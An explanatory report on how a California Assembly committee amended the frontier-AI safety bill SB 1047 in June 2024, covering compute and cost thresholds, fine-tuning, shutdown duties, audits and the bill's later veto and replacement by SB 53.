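# California's SB 1047 in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, June 2024

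## The bill, the committee and the hearing of June 18, 2024

On June 18, 2024, the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee rewrote much of Senate Bill 1047 and sent it to the Assembly Judiciary Committee by a vote of 8–0, with three members not voting. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had written the bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models check before release whether those models could cause a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid. The committee staff's 36-page *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the "staff analysis," set out the changes, which Wiener accepted at the start of the hearing. The bill later passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025.

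### Training, operations and open release

The kind of AI model SB 1047 addressed is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs large amounts of text or other data through it while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The bill measured training by counting the arithmetic operations involved, and its main threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

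The bill defines a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum, so a real training run would take longer. In June 2024 the committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The number of operations measures how much computing goes into a model, and only indirectly how dangerous the model is. It appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test.

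Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data. It takes far less computation than the original training and can change a model's behavior, including by removing its safeguards. This matters most for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The staff analysis notes that outside experts can examine open models, but not closed ones, and that people can also adapt open models for deepfake pornography or targeted propaganda. Once copies are in circulation, the original developer cannot shut them down. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about what the law could fairly require of a developer in that position.

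### The bill in print

The committee received the bill as Wiener had amended it on June 5 (the "bill in print"). It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill by certifying that its model would lack dangerous capabilities. A developer without the exemption had to guard the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, test the model after training, and avoid releasing it widely while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Developers had to send certifications and incident reports to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify their biggest customers. The bill also protected employees who reported violations and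 provided for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The $100 million condition was only two weeks old. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, the bill then covered every model above 10^26 operations, whatever its cost, along with any model likely to perform about as well. Critics worried that many models would soon pass that line. According to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, Wiener responded by adding the cost condition, indexing it to inflation and deleting the clause on similar performance. As computing power gets cheaper, smaller companies can reach a threshold set in operations alone,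 but a dollar threshold stays out of their reach. Supporters of regulation told Wiener's side that the change shortened the law's useful life, because if the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, the bill would not cover a model of that size however capable it was. The committee's staff conceded the point and left the remedy to future legislation.

Wiener also made smaller changes on June 5. A developer claiming the exemption now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing power used in its original training became responsible for the result. The shutdown requirement no longer applied to models that a developer had openly licensed to anyone. The committee later abolished the exemption and replaced both the 25 percent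 threshold and the shutdown clause, but kept the cost condition.

### A Senate bill before an Assembly committee

A California bill has to pass both the Senate and the Assembly, and each house sends it through its own committees. The Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the Assembly referred it on June 3 to two policy committees, first Privacy and Consumer Protection and then Judiciary. Each could amend the bill or stop it. The privacy committee dealt with which developers the bill covered and what they had to do, and left liability largely to Judiciary. The privacy committee's hearing on June 18 and Judiciary's on July 2 both ended in amendments and a favorable vote.

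Most of a committee's work on a bill happens before the hearing. Its consultants, who are legislative employees, study the text, write an analysis for the members and negotiate amendments with the bill's author. Josh Tosney, the committee's chief consultant, and Slater Sharp prepared the analysis of SB 1047. They described the bill "as proposed to be amended", listed the matters on which Wiener had agreed to keep working, including enforcement and whistleblower protection, and then printed the new wording. Wiener and the staff had already agreed on the amendments when he told the members that he accepted them.

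The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that the hearing followed a fixed order. The bill's author presents it, two witnesses in support and two in opposition speak for two minutes each, and anyone else present may give a name, an affiliation and a position. The members then ask questions, the author closes and the secretary calls the roll. The witnesses therefore had eight minutes in total to address SB 1047, whose structure had just changed. The witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told the members that her organization was still reviewing the amendments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, apologized for the timetable and said that her staff had been sending emails "long into the night". A former regulatory lawyer, she said she wanted a bill that people could understand and implement.

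In the California Legislature, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside organizations that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Economic Security California Action campaigns against the concentrated power of large technology companies. Encode Justice is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. The sponsors' different interests partly explain why a bill about mass-casualty weapons also provided for a public computing cluster and set rules on the pricing of computing power.

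### The staff analysis

Much of the committee's analysis is dry, as is usual in California. It summarizes the bill in 26 numbered points, explains each amendment, reprints the text, quotes letters from both sides and lists 39 organizations in support, 19 opposed and four asking for changes. But Sharp and Tosney open it with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of dangers including human extinction. The signers wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures would not change this. A page later, the staff repeat the letter's phrase about extinction in their own voice and call the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" against that danger.

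They base the general case for regulation mainly on a long passage from the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The passage begins with the Asilomar Principles, 23 aims for responsible AI development that researchers drew up in 2017 and the Legislature endorsed in 2018. It then covers federal guidance on managing AI risk and two open letters from 2023. In one, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In the other, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

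The actual argument for acting early comes last, in a quotation from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The center argues that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and that capabilities may spread quickly from the few companies with the most advanced systems to many users. A legislature that waits for concrete harm will therefore "almost certainly" act too late.

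This argument is about timing, and it is stronger on that than on the size of the danger. The letters are evidence that prominent researchers and executives were worried, which is some evidence that the worry was reasonable, but they contain no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was or how much safety testing would reduce that likelihood. One letter came from the parent organization of a sponsor of the bill. The staff were quite calm about the technology of the day, answering "Possible, but unlikely" to their own question of whether ChatGPT4 could cause a harm of the kind the bill described. Their argument requires only that a later, larger model might cause such a harm, and that a law would have to be in place before anyone knew.

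In the most unusual passage, the staff reply directly to the bill's critics. "To set the record straight," they write, the requirements "are not onerous". They say the requirements apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the risk assessments broadly match national and international guidelines and what developers already claim to do, and the duty to build in a shutdown extends only to models that a developer controls. The staff also deny that the bill creates a licensing regime, bans models above a certain size or burdens startups with exorbitant costs. They call its requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry.

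Some of this is explanation that a reader can check against the text printed further on. The text includes the $100 million condition, and the Frontier Model Division had no power to change it. The denial about licensing is accurate in a narrow sense, since no developer needed the state's permission to train or release a model. But the same amendments required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before release, and a company might see little difference between that and a license. "Not onerous" and "bare minimum" are advocacy. The analysis contains no estimate of the cost of compliance, and companies' voluntary promises to assess risks do not show what it would cost them to do so under penalty of law.

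The staff also criticized the bill as Wiener had brought it. They agreed with the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that, to claim the limited duty exemption, developers would have to vouch for a model before it existed. They found loopholes in several definitions and described one of their own fixes as "imperfect".

### From the hearing to the veto and SB 53

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
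| May 21, 2024 | Senate floor | Passed, 32–1 |
| June 18, 2024 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Passed with amendments, 8–0 |
| July 2, 2024 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Passed with amendments, 9–1 |
| August 15, 2024 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Passed with amendments, 11–3 |
| August 28, 2024 | Assembly floor | Passed; published counts differ |
| August 29, 2024 | Senate floor | Agreed to the Assembly's amendments |
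| September 29, 2024 | Governor | Vetoed |
| September 29, 2025 | Governor | Signed SB 53 |

The Assembly passed the bill by a wide majority, but reports of the floor vote differ. Wiener's office gave it as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15, and a count of 48–16 also circulates. An early LAist story, *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*, reported 41–9. Assembly members may add their votes after the roll closes if the outcome doesn't change, which probably explains why the totals grew.

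By then, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it, but in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that the state had no role. He wrote that regulating models based only on their cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that any such law had to be based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

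The first complaint points toward covering more models and the second toward covering fewer uses, but both dispute the premise that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of computing power. The staff had written in June that SB 1047 rested on that premise. In the same document, the Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Newsom agreed with that objection. A defender of the bill could answer that a model able to help someone build a weapon is dangerous in whatever setting its owner first deploys it. The veto message does not address that argument.

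Newsom then convened a working group of experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report on each new model it releases. Smaller developers above the same computing threshold publish a simpler report. Both must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute, but it sets no safety standard that models must meet.

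## Which models and developers the amended bill covered

The bill in print, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The committee kept this test and extended coverage to models made by using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune an existing covered model. Developers still made their own reasonable estimate of the $100 million cost, but they now had to use prices at the start of training, so a company could work out in advance whether the law would apply to it.

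If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a dollar buys 10^18 operations. The bill did not set that price, but the price is a useful yardstick and roughly matches what is known of real costs. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6×10^25 operations, which would cost about $36 million at that price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the actual cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

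### The power to change the thresholds

From January 1, 2027, the Frontier Model Division was to set both computing thresholds by regulation and revise them every year. If it missed the date, the original figures would stay in force until it acted. It could not change the $100 million floor. The regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to single out the models with the greatest risk of enabling a critical harm (roughly, mass casualties or $500 million in damage). Under the bill in print, the Division would only have issued guidance on such questions.

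The committee's staff gave reasons both to lower and to raise the main threshold. Training data and model designs were improving, so a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and the European Union's AI Act already used 10^25 as its threshold. But models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. If models trained with 10^27 to 10^29 operations existed in five years, rigorously testing the smaller ones might make no sense and would overwhelm the Division.

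The cost floor weakened the case for lowering the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million or less, every model that costs more than $100 million has already used more than 10^26 operations, so a lower threshold would cover no new models. A model at the European threshold would cost about $10 million at the yardstick price, far below the floor. Lowering the threshold could have made a difference only while computing power cost more than the yardstick price, and computing power tends to get cheaper. The staff left any change in the floor to future legislation. They did not mention that, until then, the Division's new power over the main threshold would affect coverage mostly if it was used to raise the threshold.

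### Fine-tuning and who answers for the result

The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for an altered model. Below it, the altered copy was a covered model derivative and remained the original developer's concern. At or above it, the copy became a new covered model, and whoever had done the fine-tuning became its developer. Compared with the 25 percent line in the bill in print, the committee's fixed figure has a very different effect as models grow:

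| Operations in original training | 25 percent line (bill in print) | Fixed line (committee amendments) | Fixed line as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 30 percent |
| 10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3 percent |
| 10^28 | 2.5×10^27 | 3×10^25 | 0.3 percent |

The amendments left slightly more fine-tuning under the original developer's responsibility for the smallest covered models, but passed responsibility to the people doing the fine-tuning far sooner for much larger ones. A fixed figure is also easier to apply, because people who fine-tune a model can count their own operations but may not know how many the original developer used. The committee struck a requirement that original developers supply enough information for that calculation.

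The staff had doubts about the new figure. The developer of a model at the main threshold would have to vouch for its safety through further training almost a third as large as the original. "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote. They cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Yet OpenAI said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The staff put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the reported training data for GPT-4.

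Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1×10^25 operations, or about 1.6×10^12 for each of the 13 trillion tokens. At that rate, one pass through 200,000 tokens takes about 3×10^17 operations, which cost roughly 30 cents at the yardstick price. The committee's threshold of 3×10^25 operations was about 90 million times higher. Training on such a small scale doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, since it may change only the model's tone or format. But removing a model's safeguards also takes far fewer operations than the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that would have put hobbyists under duties written for the largest AI companies. The committee chose a high threshold, left original developers responsible for much of other people's fine-tuning, and relied on the Division to adjust the figure as evidence came in.

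The fine-tuning rule also had no cost condition. At the yardstick price, 3×10^25 operations cost about $30 million. A company that downloaded an open covered model and spent that much on fine-tuning it would have become a developer under the bill, although the staff assured readers that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million" to train. That assurance is defensible if the original developer's spending counts toward the cost of the new model, but it was wrong as a guide to how much a company could itself spend before the law applied. The Division could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, and no minimum cost would have kept less expensive fine-tuning exempt.

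The bill's July 3 text still had this gap. Wiener closed part of it in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who used less than $10 million worth of computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that figure. Only a person's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold, because an open model may have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount before its release.

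At the yardstick price, fine-tuning a model with 3×10^25 operations would have cost $30 million, three times the new minimum. A company spending that much was therefore still covered, and the $10 million condition would have excluded nobody at first. It would have mattered only if the price of computing power fell by more than two-thirds or regulators cut the fine-tuning threshold below 10^25 operations.

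The August amendments also introduced what looks like a drafting mistake. The final text added the $10 million condition to the definition of a covered model derivative as well, so a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless it fell into another category, such as copies combined with other software. That would have left out most fine-tuned copies, including those whose safeguards someone had cheaply removed. Calvin's overview mentions no such change, and the bill called for courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, so a court might well have corrected the wording if the bill had not been vetoed.

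### The limited duty exemption

The limited duty exemption required a developer to give reasonable assurance that its model would not have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability," meaning the ability to enable a critical harm. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

To claim the exemption, a developer compared its planned model with a suitable reference model. The planned model had to be expected to score lower on all relevant benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and to have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had the exemption. The developer then certified its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a good-faith mistake could report it within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the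 model until it met the full requirements.

Wiener's June 5 amendments had already undermined this test by deleting the only part of the definition of a covered model that mentioned benchmarks. The exemption still referred to benchmarks "relevant under" that definition.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could only find out by testing the trained model. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

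That last claim goes too far, because the exemption was optional. A developer could train a model under the full set of duties, test the finished model and then claim the exemption. But the objection is sound for the certificate issued before training. The staff argued for regulating early partly because it is hard to predict what a new AI system will be able to do, yet a developer claiming the exemption before training would have had to make that prediction under penalty of perjury.

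The staff accepted the Chamber's objection and abolished the exemption, both before and after training, which made the bill stricter. They added that, given the bill's premise about computing power and risk, it made "little sense" to exempt some covered models entirely. Every developer of a covered model would need a governance program before training and a risk assessment before use or release.

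The amended bill gave developers no way to avoid its duties by showing that a model was harmless. This would have hurt developers of very large, specialized models most, because the bill's definition of an AI model was not limited to general-purpose systems. The developer of an enormous weather-forecasting model would have had the same duties as the developer of a chatbot. The problem was still hypothetical. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations in fields including biology, audio generation and game-playing.

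### Developers and copies

The bill in print defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, but excluded several groups, including computing clusters, infrastructure platforms and end users. The staff thought this left loopholes. For example, if OpenAI bought a computing cluster and used it only to train ChatGPT5, it might claim to be a computing cluster and not a developer. A court would probably have rejected that claim, but a company facing heavy penalties could have used the wording to argue it. The definition was also too broad in places, since a person who downloads an open model might be said to own a copy.

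The committee instead defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either by training a new model with enough computing power or by fine-tuning a covered model past the threshold. The staff wanted to reach those "in the position to comply", and only the company that trains a model can take precautions before training begins. One weakness is that ownership no longer mattered, so under the text as written, a company that bought a finished model would not become its developer.

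The staff found a similar loophole in the rules on copies. Before the amendments, the bill exempted "derivative models" from most requirements and counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, no matter who held it. A developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware and argue that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives" as well as the models themselves. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies fine-tuned below the threshold, and copies altered in other ways, such as by giving the model access to new tools.

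The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a different complaint about derivatives, arguing that the bill favored the largest existing models and products built on them over newcomers training their own, and would entrench the dominant companies. The amendments kept this difference in treatment, because a startup could still fine-tune another company's model below the threshold without becoming a developer. But a newcomer training its own model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $100 million on computing power, which few startups could afford.

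### From the final 2024 text to SB 53

By the end of August 2024, the bill no longer provided for a Frontier Model Division. The Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds instead, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The regulations had to cover models that posed "significant" risk, rather than "the greatest risk" as in the June text. This would have given the agency more room to include models that were not among the riskiest.

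SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the training-cost test. It covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use, so it excludes the specialized models that SB 1047 would have covered. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a summary of the law, the count of operations includes fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model of this size. The $500 million revenue test for a "large frontier developer" uses the previous year's revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

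Revenue is easier to verify than a developer's own estimate of training costs, and a revenue test does not weaken as computing power gets cheaper. But revenue measures the size of a company's business, not the danger of its models. A startup with billions from investors but few customers could train a model well above the threshold and still have only the lighter duties.

The power to update the thresholds shrank during 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a bill that let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The Attorney General had to aim for definitions that companies could apply before training and outsiders could verify, and needed new legislation to add less wealthy developers or those well behind the frontier. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September,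 according to a later committee analysis, amendments meant to satisfy opponents had raised that threshold to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing thresholds itself, but SB 53 only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

The debate over scope has since reopened. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California faces in putting SB 53 into practice. Eight days after its publication, Newsom's office released recommendations that go much further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, which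 would extend some duties well beyond developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the most advanced models in June 2024 were closer to the threshold than the staff's figure of a tenth. GPT-4 was at about a fifth of the threshold and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at half, though both figures are imprecise. Eight months after the hearing, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6×10^26 operations to train. It was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

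At least three models have now passed the threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates. They are Grok-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26, and Grok 4, at about 5×10^26, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers often publish too little information for an estimate. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds, much as the staff had argued in 2024.

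That projection may prove too high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies have put much of their computing power into experiments on more efficient training. Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which also suggests that the number of training operations is an imperfect guide to capability. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. It also states that no current model meets the threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 contradicts this.

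Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10^26 operations. If that is right, the training would have cost about $150 million at the yardstick price, enough to make it a covered model under SB 1047. If computing power had been a little more than a third cheaper, the cost would have fallen below the bill's $100 million floor and the model would not have been covered. The model would exceed SB 53's threshold at any price, because that threshold is based on operations rather than cost.

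## What the amendments required of developers and the state

Once a model counted as covered, its developer had to keep it from causing or enabling a "critical harm." Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a definition with four limbs:

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, in one incident or several related ones.
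3. A model acting autonomously causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it with the required state of mind.
4. Some other harm to public safety and security is comparably severe.

The bill gave no figure for "mass casualties," so a developer could not tell whether twenty deaths would be enough.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

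The bill in print referred to "hazardous capabilities" in some places and "critical harms" in others, and it defined critical harm by reference to the harms listed under hazardous capability. The committee kept only the term critical harm, which made the bill easier to read but also changed what a developer had to show. Under the bill in print, a developer's safety tests had to look for hazardous capabilities, including those that emerged only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate them. Under the amendments, the tests had to show that the model posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, so a capable model with strong safeguards could pass.

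The old definition also counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The staff thought this excluded too much and gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. They wrote that the bill might not cover the robot because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

The example doesn't quite work, because a robot that stabs five people causes neither $500 million in damage nor, on any ordinary reading, mass casualties, so it falls outside the amended definition too. Thousands of robots running on one model might cause mass casualties, but one person with a knife could not, so the old exclusion would probably not have protected the developer. The committee made a more important change by adding mass casualties to the harms that counted for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. The bill in print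 counted only damage of at least $500 million in those cases, while the amended version covered large-scale killing regardless of the monetary damage.

The committee also narrowed the third limb from any violation of the Penal Code to serious or violent felonies. The limb might therefore no longer have covered a model that stole $600 million through online fraud, since California does not usually class fraud as a serious or violent felony. The California Legislature's July 3 text widened the limb again, to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

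### Publicly available information

According to Wiener and the sponsors, the old exclusion was meant to protect developers whose models repeated information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee rewrote it to cover only that. A harm would not count as critical if it came from information in a model's output that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The exclusion would apply if an attacker got weapon instructions from a chatbot that were also in a library book, but not if the model had worked out instructions that appeared nowhere else.

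The staff admitted two flaws in this wording. First, advanced AI would in effect inherit protections from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Second, information found online might have come from another advanced AI model, so one model's dangerous output could excuse the next model that repeated it. The July 3 text addressed the second flaw by requiring that the information be accessible "from sources other than a covered model". Output from smaller models could still count as a public source, and the concern about Section 230 remained.

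Neither version dealt well with public facts scattered across dozens of specialist papers, which a model might assemble into a method for making a weapon. In August, Wiener limited the exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. Calvin explained that a harm would now count if a model had expertly combined obscure virology papers to help someone make a bioweapon.

### Duties before training

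Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down promptly and to adopt a written safety and security protocol, on which most of the other duties depended.

The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from certainty, that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to describe the tests and results that would provide this assurance for the model and its derivatives, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year and send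 the Frontier Model Division a copy.

The bill did not prescribe any particular test, which was sensible because nobody in 2024 knew which tests would suit a model several times larger than any in existence. But this left each company to write the standard for its own work. The main check was that the Attorney General could ask a court to apply the phrase "unreasonable risk" to a protocol that was too lenient.

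### Duties before release and afterwards

Before using or releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially or publicly.

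The wording required a developer to assess a model before using it, but the developer could hardly test the model without using it. In August the California Legislature exempted training and reasonable evaluation. It also extended the ban on dangerous models to most other internal uses, so a company could no longer use such a model to write its own software, even if it kept the model off the market.

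Developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year while it remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification and describe how they had checked it. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. These included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and autonomous behavior that no user had requested. The committee required reports only of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under the bill in print, developers had to report the theft of a non-exempt model's weights whether or not it increased that risk.

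### What became stricter

Before the amendments, the bill required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The staff consulted the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which associates "refrain" with resisting a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best. The amendments changed the wording to "shall not." A court would probably have read the old wording as a ban anyway, since "shall refrain" is common legal language for one.

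Two changes that the staff did not discuss were more substantive. The old rule concerned the risk that an individual would use the model to cause a critical harm, and the amendments added the risk that the model might cause harm on its own. The old rule also applied only when a developer started to use or release a model. Under the new one, a developer that discovered an unreasonable risk a year after release would have had to stop using the model commercially.

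The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. Before the amendments, the bill required the Division only to set up an optional system for accrediting auditors. Developers would now need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, so an auditor who refused to issue one or lacked time to finish the audit could delay a release.

### What became looser

The amendments required developers only to consider applicable guidance. The bill's June 5 text had required them to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as well as the best practices of comparable companies. Taken literally, that would have made official advice legally binding and required developers to adopt their competitors' voluntary precautions.

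The committee also struck a rule against starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The rule partly survived indirectly, because developers still needed a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce such a model. But the risk itself no longer barred training, so a developer with an adequate protocol could start and discover the danger later. The staff explained most of the main amendments but did not mention this deletion, which appears only in the marked-up text.

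### Shutting down a downloaded copy

The shutdown rule had alarmed open-source developers more than almost anything else in the bill. The bill in print defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative on machines that the developer or a cluster operator controlled. The California Chamber of Commerce called the June 5 exception for open licenses "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The committee redefined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and all derivatives that the developer controlled.

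If a student downloads an open covered model and runs it on her own machine, the developer does not need to be able to stop her unmodified copy, because it is a covered model derivative outside the developer's control. The same is true if she fine-tunes the copy below the bill's threshold. The developer must still be able to stop copies on its own servers, which it can do by switching off the hardware. The staff told open-source developers they could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

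That reassurance was fair, but it did not address the harder problem for companies that publish their models. Although the bill did not require them to recall copies, its duties on safeguards and release covered all derivatives, including those outside the developer's control. Before publishing the weights, a company had to consider what others could do with them after some cheap fine-tuning, and it could not publish them if the risk was unreasonable.

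The new definition also had a drafting flaw. It described a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three things listed, so a developer that could halt only its training runs might have claimed to comply. The August text changed "any" to "all".

### The Board of Frontier Models

The Frontier Model Division would gain new powers over the computing thresholds and the accreditation of auditors. The staff pointed out that it would therefore decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. The Division would also have to review developers' certifications, publish anonymized incident reports, advise the Attorney General on violations and draft model jury instructions. Fees on the companies it oversaw would fund it.

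The committee placed the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and moved it from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency. The Governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the Senate would have to confirm all three. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one member. The staff hoped this mix would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

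Supervision made sense for an office with so much discretion, but the composition of the Board was less convincing. The June text reserved a seat for the regulated industry but none for an expert in AI safety, weapons or cybersecurity, and it did not bar members from holding shares in regulated companies. By August the bill provided for nine members, including an expert in each of those three fields, and barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from serving. In both versions, the Governor would appoint a majority of the Board.

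### Wiener's commitments and the later amendments

Wiener agreed to keep working with the committee on six matters:

- enforcement, together with the Assembly Judiciary Committee;
- stronger whistleblower protection, also with Judiciary;
- moving CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, from the Department of Technology to California's university system;
- the structure and duties of the Board;
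- the exception for publicly available information;
- clearer wording and standard industry terms.

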